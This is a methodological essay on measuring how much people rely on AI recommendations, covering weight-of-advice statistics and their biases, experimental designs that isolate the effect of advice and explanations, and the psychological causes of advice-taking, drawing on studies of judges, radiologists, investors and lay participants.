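Two trials are enough to see both effects. A person believes the answer is 10, sees advice of 14 and gives it a true weight of 0.5, so her final response is 12 each time. Her first response is 9 on one trial and 11 on the other. The shifts are 3 and 1, the gaps are 5 and 3, and the ratios are 0.60 and 0.33. Their average is 0.47. A regression line through zero has a slope of (3 × 5 + 1 × 3)/(5² + 3²) = 18/34, or 0.53. (For a line through zero, V in the formula is the average squared gap, here 16.)

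With a true weight of 0.3 and a typical true gap of ten points, so that V = 100 and g = 10, the formulas give these results:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Regression slope | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The bias can be serious unless the gaps are large. If V is 16 and s² is 4, a person who ignores the advice has an expected slope of 4/20, or 0.2. She appears to give the AI a fifth of the weight because she corrected her own errors. When gaps are close to zero, the approximation for the average ratio becomes inaccurate, and a few extreme values can dominate the mean.

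All this assumes that people return to their underlying belief. If a person instead adjusts the number she first entered, her error carries over to the final response and neither method is biased. Adjusting the first number is more plausible when the screen shows it, as it did for Yaniv's students. Random variation in the final response makes both estimates less precise but does not bias them, as long as it is unrelated to the first error and the researchers do not cut the weights.

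### A forecasting study with two different orders

The choice between pooling trials and averaging ratios had a large effect in one experiment. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people on a university course to play a city manager and make forecasts, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After each first forecast, participants saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a company's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommended numbers in advance.

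| Source of advice | Pooled weight | Average of participants' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Participants relied most on the company AI according to the pooled weights, but least on it according to the averages, which put the human expert first.

Both columns describe the same forecasts. For the pooled weight, Liu and Sinchaisri found the single value that best fitted all the shifts for a source. This is equivalent to averaging the individual ratios weighted by their squared gaps, so a trial with a gap of 100 counts 100 times as much as one with a gap of 10. For the other column, they averaged each participant's ratios, then averaged those results across participants, so the size of a gap made no difference once the gap reached five units.

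The plain average and the pooled weight can rank two sources in opposite orders. In an invented example, people give one source a weight of 0.2 at a gap of 10 and 0.7 at a gap of 100. Its plain average is 0.45, but its pooled weight is about 0.70. They give another source a weight of 0.5 at both gaps, so both figures are 0.5. The first source ranks higher on the pooled weight and lower on the average.

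The pooled weights exceeded the averages for all three sources, which means that participants tended to close a larger share of the gap when it was large. People who knew little about a task may have started far from the advice and then relied on it heavily. Noise in the first forecasts would also raise the pooled weights relative to the averages. Very small gaps do not seem to explain the difference, because excluding gaps below ten units changed the averages by at most 0.02. However, ten units is small compared with the average first error in this part of the game, about 69.

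Neither ranking is reliable. The 95% confidence intervals for the pooled weights overlap widely, from 0.42 to 0.79 for the company AI and from 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert. None of the differences between the participant averages was significant (p = 0.379, 0.178 and 0.478). The sources also appeared with different tasks and in a fixed order, so even a clear difference could have come from the tasks. When Liu and Sinchaisri added five participants they had excluded from the main analysis, the pooled weight for the company AI rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

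## Which experimental designs isolate the effect of a recommendation?

The effect of a recommendation is the difference between the decision a person makes with it and the decision she would have made without it. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to know a third decision. Suppose a participant would predict a grade of 13 with no AI, 12 after seeing a recommendation of 10, and 11.5 if an explanation came with the recommendation. Then:

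- effect of the recommendation = 12 − 13 = −1
- effect of the explanation = 11.5 − 12 = −0.5

An experiment that compares only "no AI" with "recommendation plus explanation" would find a difference of −1.5 but could not separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the explanation.

Nobody can give all three answers as if seeing the case for the first time, because a person who has seen the recommendation cannot unsee it. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing answers from the same person's earlier answer, other people's answers or other cases.

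### Answering before and after

In the before-and-after design that Shafti and colleagues used, a participant's first response serves as an estimate of what her final response would have been without the AI. Each participant is compared with herself, so the comparison isn't distorted if some participants are generally more pessimistic about grades than others. This is also the only basic design that measures how far each participant's initial response was from the recommendation, which is needed to calculate the weight of advice.

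The drawback is that the shift includes everything that changes between the two answers, and people revise without advice. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess. One group guessed again immediately and another group three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the mean squared errors from that experiment:

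| | Second guess immediately (255 people) | Second guess after three weeks (173 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 555 | 542 |
| Second guess | 638 | 610 |
| Average of the two guesses | 508 | 447 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either. Compared with the first guess alone, averaging reduced squared error by 8% in the immediate group and 18% in the delayed group. The errors partly cancelled because they were not perfectly correlated. The figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.7 for immediate guesses and 0.55 after three weeks. Steegen and colleagues repeated both versions in a preregistered study and again found that averaging helped.

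A participant in a response-shift experiment could therefore become more accurate even if she ignored the AI, by thinking again and settling on an answer between her first and second guesses. It is less clear how often this happens, because Vul and Pashler told people to give a different second answer, while participants in response-shift experiments may keep their first.

A second-look control directly measures how much people change their answers without advice. Researchers randomly assign some participants to answer twice without seeing the AI's recommendation, with the same delay and invitation to revise as those who receive advice. They still calculate the recommendation for each case, then measure how far these participants' answers move towards it.

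This control can also correct for noise in the first response. In the earlier example, where noise alone produced a regression slope of 0.20, people who gave the advice a true weight of 0.3 would have a slope of 0.44. A second-look group would provide an estimate of the 0.20 slope due to noise. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.44 and dividing the resulting 0.24 by 1 − 0.20 gives the true weight of 0.3.

Participants in all 12 branches of Shafti and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's prediction, so the results cannot show how much they would have revised their decisions without it. Comparisons between branches are more reliable, as long as people in different branches were equally inclined to reconsider their decisions.

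### Does answering first change the final answer?

A second-look control does not remove the effect of committing to an answer, because everyone in the experiment commits to one. A participant who has entered 13 may be reluctant to abandon it, or may have thought harder about the pupil than if she had seen the AI's answer first. Either would make her less likely to follow the recommendation.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affects decisions, using 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. An AI flagged any finding for which its confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, while the other eight made a diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the flags.

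The radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered before seeing them. Both figures are high partly because most findings were plainly absent. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Both differences were significant at the 10% level that Fogliato and colleagues used, but the groups were small, and the second difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

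The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that the estimated effect of the AI depends on the comparison used. This group judged about 1,160 flagged findings and changed 47 of those answers from absent to present, which raised the share marked present by about 4 percentage points, from 61% to 65%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked about 71% as present, about 10 points more than the first group did before seeing the flags. Some of that larger gap may come from differences between the eight people in one group and the eleven in the other.

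Radiologists who saw the flags from the start were only slightly more accurate overall than those who answered before seeing them (91% against 90%), because they also followed the AI more when it was wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who answered first.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a similar reduction in overreliance among lay people. They showed photographs of meals to 199 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI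 picked the wrong ingredient, people in these last three conditions followed its suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately.

The 48% figure combines all three ways of slowing people down, so it does not isolate the effect of answering first. The three did not differ significantly. Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering first slightly improved predictions and another, also led by Fogliato, that detected no difference in accuracy or in how much people anchored on the AI.

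If answering first does reduce reliance, a response-shift experiment will underestimate the influence of a system that shows its advice immediately. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, point out that most researchers ask for an independent decision first, although people don't use AI this way in practice. But the before-and-after design does match ordinary use in a hospital that requires doctors to record a diagnosis before they open the AI's report.

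### Giving the same cases to different people

Researchers can avoid the first answer by showing the same pupil to different people under different conditions. Nobody sees a pupil twice, and each group goes through all the conditions with different pupils:

| | Pupils 1–10 | Pupils 11–20 | Pupils 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and explanation |
| Group B | Recommendation | Recommendation and explanation | No AI |
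| Group C | Recommendation and explanation | No AI | Recommendation |

Every pupil and every participant appears in every condition, so it does not matter that some pupils are harder to predict, and it matters little if one group of participants is more optimistic than another. Nagendran and colleagues used this kind of design to study intensive care doctors' prescriptions.

A condition with no AI can reveal effects that a comparison between ways of presenting advice would miss. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some participants answered with no AI. On the questions where the AI was wrong, they found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The figure was 8% for participants who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and 27% for those whom the researchers slowed down. Slowing people down recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all questions, including those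 where the AI was right, people did better with its help (56 to 57%) than without it (42%).

Because each person sees a case only once, researchers cannot observe how she would have answered in another condition. They can compare average answers between conditions, but to calculate an individual's weight of advice they need a substitute for her first response, such as the average answer of people who judged the same case alone.

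Experience in one condition can also carry over into the next. Someone who has read explanations for ten pupils may have learned that past failures matter and may use this when she judges the next ten alone, so her "no AI" answers would be partly influenced by the AI. Shafti and colleagues' experiment has a related problem, because some participants in the no-explanation condition had seen matched explanations during practice. Varying the order of conditions stops carry-over from always favouring the same one. Keeping each person in a single condition avoids carry-over altogether but requires more people.

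### Randomising whether the recommendation appears

Outside the laboratory, each case usually comes up once and needs one real decision. Researchers can still randomize whether the decision-maker sees a recommendation.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person may go free on a signature or must deposit cash as bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. It came with an overall recommendation of signature or cash.

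*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and in 69.9% when it was hidden. Showing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation, so a researcher who saw only the cases where it was shown could easily have mistaken that agreement for the recommendation's influence.

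The recommendation did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. Accuracy was difficult to measure because nobody can observe whether a person who had to post bail would have behaved well if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore estimated the change in the number of errors instead of the number itself. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and 600 are released on a signature and behave well when the judge decides alone, compared with 620 when the judge sees the recommendation. Because people were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number who would behave well if released on a signature. If 20 more of them were released this way, about 20 fewer had to post bail unnecessarily.

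The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if the judge told someone that a computer had classified him as dangerous and he acted differently because of it. The analysis also assumes that recommendations in earlier cases do not influence later decisions. A judge who sees the assessment in half of all cases might learn what it tends to recommend and apply the same reasoning in the other half, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

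Randomising in this way measures the average effect on real decisions but does not identify which decisions changed. A 5.6-point rise in agreement could mean that the judge switched towards the recommendation in 5.6% of cases, or switched towards it in 10% and away from it in 4.4%. In Dane County, the judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The small change in agreement is typical of the field. Dyevre (2026) reviews AI in criminal courts in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

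### Randomising what the recommendation says

Researchers can also show everyone a recommendation and vary its content. If two otherwise similar groups receive different advice, any difference between their final decisions must come from the advice or chance.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then change their own allocation. Half received an aggressive portfolio, with 30% of the money in one of the riskiest products, and the rest received a conservative one, with 40% in the two safest. Half of each group also saw a short rationale for the recommendation.

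Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. If everyone had copied the advice, the two groups' final averages would have differed by 1. The actual difference was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43) after adjusting for small differences in people's starting positions. They call this figure the pass-through, because it is the share of the difference between the recommendations that reached people's portfolios.

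Second thoughts do not distort the difference between the groups as long as they shift both groups equally. Suppose the advice alone would leave the groups at 0.60 and 0.23, but reflection also makes everyone more cautious and lowers both figures by 0.10. The groups then finish at 0.50 and 0.13, and the difference is still 0.37.

Other ways of describing the same data suggest more influence. Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of that group moved at least partly towards the advice. On average, they made about half of the recommended change, but close to half of their revision, measured by squared length, went in directions the AI had not suggested. So the number of people who revise is a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them.

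No group revised without advice, so Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot credit the AI with improvements among people who started with inefficient portfolios. They did check whether participants had merely rebalanced in a direction common to both recommendations. Participants' changes in each product followed the recommendation they had seen (coefficient 0.369) and were unrelated to the one they had not seen (0.001).

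Varying only the content of a recommendation cannot measure the effect of receiving advice rather than none. Both recommendations spread the money over at least seven products, so if seeing either one encouraged people to hold more products, that effect would largely cancel out in the comparison. Participants had committed to a portfolio before they saw the AI's, and pass-through might have been higher if they had seen it from the start.

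Comparing recommendations with and without a rationale tests the effect of explanation separately. Pass-through was 0.41 with a rationale and 0.32 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.179). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.04 to 0.22. The results are therefore consistent with the rationale having no effect or increasing pass-through by more than half.

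### Revealing the recommendation and explanation in stages

A participant can also answer three times. For example, she might predict 13 alone, change this to 12 when she sees the recommendation, and settle on 11.5 when she sees the explanation. The last change is an estimate of the explanation's effect for one person and one case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used this staged design.

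The staged design needs its own second-look control, in which some participants get a third chance to answer without seeing an explanation. Even with this control, the other participants see the explanation only after they have decided how far to follow the recommendation. The explanation also has less room to change their answers. A participant who started three points from a recommendation of 10 and moved one point closer has only two points left to move. If she had moved all the way to 10, even an excellent explanation could not have brought her closer.

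An explanation might have more effect if it arrived with the recommendation, before the user had reacted to the recommendation alone. The staged design, which shows the recommendation first and the explanation second, suits a system that displays explanations only on request. For a system that shows both at once, a better test is to give one group the recommendation alone and another group the recommendation with its explanation.

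### Inferring reliance without a first answer

Tejeda and colleagues use a statistical model to infer how much people rely on an AI when it is available from the start. Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a participant correctly identifies 60% of a certain type of image on her own. When the AI's answer is on the screen and is correct, she is right 84% of the time. If she adopts its answer for a proportion r of the images and otherwise does as well as she would alone, then

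0.84 = r + (1 − r) × 0.60,

which gives r = 0.60. She relied on the AI for 60% of the images, although nobody asked her for a first response. The full model goes further and estimates how reliance changes from trial to trial with the person's confidence and the AI's.

This avoids the effects of commitment but relies on assumptions about how people decide. If the participant looks less carefully at images when the AI is present, her own accuracy may fall below 60%. She would then have to rely on the AI more often to be right 84% of the time, so the calculation would underestimate r. A model that describes only an average decision-maker can also obscure differences between people. *Mix and Match* proposes treating users as a mixture of types, each with its own pattern of reliance.

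### Practice, order and incentives

Participants should practice with feedback if the experiment tests how experienced users respond to a system, and should have no practice if it tests a new system. In either case, every group needs the same amount of practice. Shafti and colleagues found that average error did not fall during their 30 practice trials. This is weak evidence that the explanations shown during practice did not teach participants about grades, although an average over all participants could hide learning in some branches of the experiment.

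Experimenters can unintentionally keep giving feedback during the test. Shafti and colleagues showed participants their cumulative score after every second test trial to keep them motivated, and an attentive participant could have used it to work out whether following the AI helped.

The order of cases matters because people who see an AI make its worst mistake on the second trial may lose confidence in it for the remaining trials. Fogliato and colleagues shuffled the images separately for each radiologist, so that no image always came early.

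If researchers reward only the final response, as Yaniv did, participants have little reason to think carefully before the advice appears. They may enter a rough guess and wait, which makes the later shift look like influence from the advice. Paying for one of the two responses, chosen at random, gives them a reason to take both seriously. Buçinca and colleagues gave three dollars to the top performer in each batch of participants. Such a prize gives participants little reason to follow the AI, because copying advice that everyone can see barely helps them beat the others. Paying for accuracy on each case avoids this problem.

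### People, cases and sample size

Researchers usually want to generalize from the people and cases in an experiment to other people and other cases, but many analyses account for variation among people or among cases, not both. Shafti and colleagues' tests used averages for each pupil, so if one group included several cautious people, their caution would affect all 30 averages and count as 30 pieces of evidence. Buçinca and colleagues included differences between people in their statistical model but not differences between meals, so their results could depend on which meals they chose.

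A mixed-effects model can let the average answer and the effect of the explanation vary between people and between cases. Adding people cannot make up for having too few cases. Suppose an explanation's effect on the weight of advice varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten cases, the average effect has a standard error of at least 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, so the experiment could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 0.18, however many people took part. With 30 cases, that limit falls to about 0.10.

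The number of people sets a similar limit. In the following illustration, each person takes part in one condition, and the average weight of advice varies between people with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.3. The smallest difference between two conditions that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is approximately

2.8 × SD × √(2/n),

where n is the number of people in each condition. With 28 people per condition, roughly the number in Shafti and colleagues' study for each combination of AI and explanation, this comes to 0.22. Smaller differences require many more people:

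| Difference in weight of advice | People needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 28 |
| 0.15 | 63 |
| 0.10 | 141 |
| 0.05 | 565 |

A difference of 0.22 is large, since Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of only 0.27. In Burkart and colleagues' experiment, the difference between no explanation and a LIME explanation was 0.14. Detecting a difference of that size would require about 72 people per condition under these assumptions.

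It is harder still to test whether an explanation has a larger effect with a good AI than with a poor one, because the test compares two differences. With 28 people in each of the four groups, the limit rises to about 0.32. Having each person take part in several conditions would lower it, because their general tendency to follow advice would cancel out, but would also bring back the risk of carry-over.

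### A minimum design for comparing two explanation methods

Few published experiments include the necessary comparisons. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. Most of the studies had shortcomings, such as lacking a baseline condition or placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the recommendation.

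A researcher who wants to compare two methods, such as LIME and SHAP, needs at least the following:

1. One AI model and one set of at least 30 cases, including some that the model gets wrong, with the same recommendations in every condition that shows them.
2. Four groups, with people assigned at random: no AI, recommendation only, recommendation with LIME, and recommendation with SHAP.
3. The same practice for everyone, with feedback on the model's accuracy but no explanations.
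4. One answer to each case, in random order, with the AI's output on the screen from the start and a payment for accuracy.
5. An analysis, chosen in advance, that treats both people and cases as samples and reports the size of the errors as well as the distance from the recommendation.

Comparing the LIME and SHAP groups shows which method changes decisions more. Comparing each with the recommendation-only group shows the effect of adding that explanation, and comparing the recommendation-only group with the no-AI group shows the effect of the recommendation by itself. The researcher can add a placebo group to test whether the content of the explanation matters. If she wants a weight of advice for every trial, she can ask participants to answer before they see the AI's recommendation, but then she needs a second-look control and a group that sees the recommendation immediately.

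Under the assumptions in the table above, detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two methods would take about 560 people across the four groups, more than three times as many as Shafti and colleagues recruited. Without first responses, it would probably take even more people, because other people's average answer is a less precise baseline than a person's own first answer.

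## Which psychological factors can produce the same shift?

A well-controlled experiment can show that a recommendation changed people's answers without showing why. Suppose three participants each predict a grade of 13, see a recommendation of 10 and finish at 12. The first knows little about schools and would have welcomed anyone's opinion. The second thinks highly of computer models but is reluctant to give up her own number. The third did not read the explanation and moved a point because she was asked to answer again. All three gave the advice a weight of one third, but they would probably behave differently if the model got worse or the explanation changed.

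A shift can come from the person, their view of the adviser, the explanation or the situation. Each cause tends to produce a recognizable pattern in the data, but confirming most of them requires a control group or an extra measurement.

### The person

People may hold on to an answer simply because they gave it. If so, those who answer before seeing the advice should follow it less than those who see it from the start, and *Who Goes First?* found this pattern among veterinary radiologists. But answering first may also make people think harder about the case, so a stricter test would give some participants a stranger's estimate as their starting point. If they abandon it more readily than an equally accurate estimate of their own, that would suggest people favor an answer because it is theirs.

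Confidence is a separate cause, because a person can feel unsure of an answer and still be attached to it. People generally take more advice when they are unsure, so if confidence is a cause, the shift should be larger on cases where the participant was less confident beforehand. One participant in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment said, "When I was confident, I didn't change my answer regardless of the AIs."

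Researchers need to ask about confidence before the advice appears, because advice changes it. In the task where Tsuchiya and Baba's participants predicted whether someone would want a second date, average confidence rose from 3.50 to 3.81 on a 0-to-6 scale after advice from one model. A correlation between confidence and acceptance is hard to interpret when it is unclear which came first. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that higher confidence in a decision was associated with lower acceptance of the AI's advice. Confident people may have rejected the advice, or people who accepted it may have felt less sure of the result.

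Expertise should also reduce the shift, since someone who knows more has less to gain from advice. But one experiment suggests that people's opinion of their own skill can matter more than their actual skill. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that sometimes withholds its advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their choice.

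One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, then saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice that differed from their first choice, so the share who accepted it is a switch fraction. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

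| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| The other 340 | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Withholding advice affected people with higher and lower opinions of their skills differently (p = 0.016 after adjusting for confidence, response time and other factors), though the drop in the lower group was not significant on its own. When Wolczynski and colleagues replaced the self-ratings with the accuracy of people's first answers, the difference in effect disappeared, so people's beliefs about their ability seem to have mattered more than the ability itself. But long-held beliefs like these can't be randomly assigned, and people who think they are good with money may differ from others in many ways.

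Among self-perceived experts who had started with a poor option, acceptance rose from 60.6% before advice was withheld to 67.2% afterwards, while in the group that always received advice it fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. Withholding advice seems mainly to have prevented the decline that occurred when the advice never stopped.

On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well, so the comparison was not simply between advice and silence. Those people may have tired of needless corrections. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people the AI disagreed with more often accepted less advice later, but there were too few self-perceived experts to rule this out.

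### The view of the adviser

Two well-known findings about how people respond to algorithms seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, even after seeing the algorithm do better. They lost confidence faster when an algorithm made a mistake than when a human made the same one. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely, as measured by weight of advice, when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

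The conflict may come partly from what participants had to decide. Choosing a forecaster means handing the task over, whereas a person who receives advice keeps the final say. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Participants in a response-shift experiment can always do that, so the method may detect less aversion than a choice between forecasters would.

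The task also affects whether people prefer AI or a human. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and do not think the decision needs personal treatment. People favoured AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27) when both conditions held, and favoured humans by half a standard deviation (d = −0.50) otherwise. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) notes that people readily consult AI about stock trends, but patients often prefer a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if the AI is more accurate.

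This account fits the older findings, but it comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways. Appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so questionnaire results may overstate how much people will use an AI's advice. To test for aversion or appreciation directly, a researcher can show everyone the same numerical advice and randomly label it as coming from an AI or a person. Any difference in how much weight people give the advice must then come from the label or chance.

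If Dietvorst and colleagues are right about the effect of seeing errors, the shift should shrink soon after a participant sees the AI make a mistake, and by more than it would after a human adviser made the same mistake. But the shift can also shrink over time for other reasons. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, participants who considered themselves experts accepted less and less advice, although the AI never recommended a poor option and nobody received feedback. An experiment can separate the effect of errors from a decline over time by showing some people an error early, some late and others not at all.

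*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as favouring an automated recommendation over one's own judgment even when better information contradicts it. The review covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants and distinguishes acting on a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Most response-shift experiments can detect only wrong actions, because they show a recommendation every time. To detect failures to act, an experiment needs cases in which the AI gives no warning of an important problem.

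A participant who follows wrong advice isn't necessarily showing automation bias. If she knows nothing about the subject, she may reasonably copy a system that is usually right. To detect the bias, the experiment needs cases in which the AI is wrong and the participant can see evidence against it. It also helps to record whether she looks at that evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked AI verdicts on factual claims. Those who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often (r = 0.43), while those who relied on the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

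### The explanation

The mere presence of an explanation may persuade people. The idea comes from an experiment at a library photocopier, in which a researcher asked people to let her go ahead of them to copy five pages. About 60% agreed when she gave no reason, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values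 and how certain the system was.

| Explanation | Chose the salad | Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 3 |
| Placebo | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 5 |

Four people chose salad after the placebo explanation and four after the real one, but their reasons differed. Those given the placebo said they wanted the best result for the mother and put the algorithm's recommendation above her tastes. Those given the real explanation mentioned the system's high certainty.

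With ten people in each group, the evidence for a placebo effect is weak. If the explanations made no difference, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would still occur in about 9% of such experiments. The placebo also included a claim about the salad, that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", which gave them a reason to choose it. A cleaner experiment would leave such claims out or give them to every group.

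Eiband and colleagues recommend using a placebo explanation as a baseline alongside the usual condition with no explanation. The difference between no explanation and a placebo measures the effect of an explanation's presence, and the difference between a placebo and a real explanation measures the effect of its content. The presence of an explanation does not always make people more likely to follow the AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw bogus explanations, which gave plausible reasons that did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants generally leaned towards their own intuition. People who can judge the reasons for themselves may reject weak ones and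 the prediction that comes with them.

An explanation's wording and length can increase a shift even when its reasons are no better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people given long written explanations tended to believe whatever sounded plausible, without checking its accuracy or logic. In an experiment's results, this effect shows up as people switching to the AI's answer more often, whether it is right or wrong.

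Written explanations had roughly this effect on some participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Among people with no previous experience of AI who saw written explanations, 76.7% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Experienced people switched less overall and were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need to present the same reasons in short and long versions, or in rough and polished ones.

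Explanations also differ in how well they match a person's own reasons. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or did not. When the explanations made little sense, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. Unfamiliar reasons may therefore make a person doubt the AI.

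The person making the decision may also doubt her own judgment. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments with professionals. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of apartments. In the other, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its prediction. Beforehand, some saw SHAP charts of how the model generally used each input, and three examples.

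The charts did not change how people solved the task, but people's confidence became a better guide to their performance, and they delegated more often and more effectively. These improvements occurred mainly when the model's logic differed from people's own, which reduced their overconfidence. For example, a loan officer who learns that the model gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client may start to wonder whether she judges new clients well.

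So the same mismatch could reduce reliance in one setting and increase it in another. The direction may depend on whether people trust the system more than their own judgment, but the two experiments differed in so many respects that this is only a guess. A response-shift experiment could test it by asking participants for their reasons before showing them the advice. Shafti and colleagues already had participants mark which facts they had used, so researchers could easily compare those facts with the longest bars in the LIME chart. A confidence rating after the explanation would then show whether participants had come to doubt themselves.

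Agreeing with the AI's reasons is also different from agreeing with its answer. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. They used a values questionnaire to predict which decision and reasons each person would favour. When asked which adviser they would rather consult, participants most often chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of the choices, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched both. Participants did not revise a decision, so the study shows which advice people seek, not which advice changes their decisions. It suggests that people may be more willing to hear an unwelcome recommendation when the reasons for it fit their values.

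### The situation

Considering advice takes effort, which people can save by either copying the AI or ignoring it. These reactions can cancel out when results are averaged. Romeo and Conti report that people are more likely to trust a system's output too much when it is harder to check. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI results because working out what to do with them was so demanding.

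Wolczynski and colleagues thought effort explained their result. Self-perceived experts rated the mental burden of the tasks at 2.14 out of 5 when the AI sometimes withheld advice, compared with 2.64 when it always advised. Other participants rated it 2.81 in both conditions. But the lower burden accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in experts' acceptance. Participants also rated the burden after they had finished, so accepting the advice may have made the tasks feel easier.

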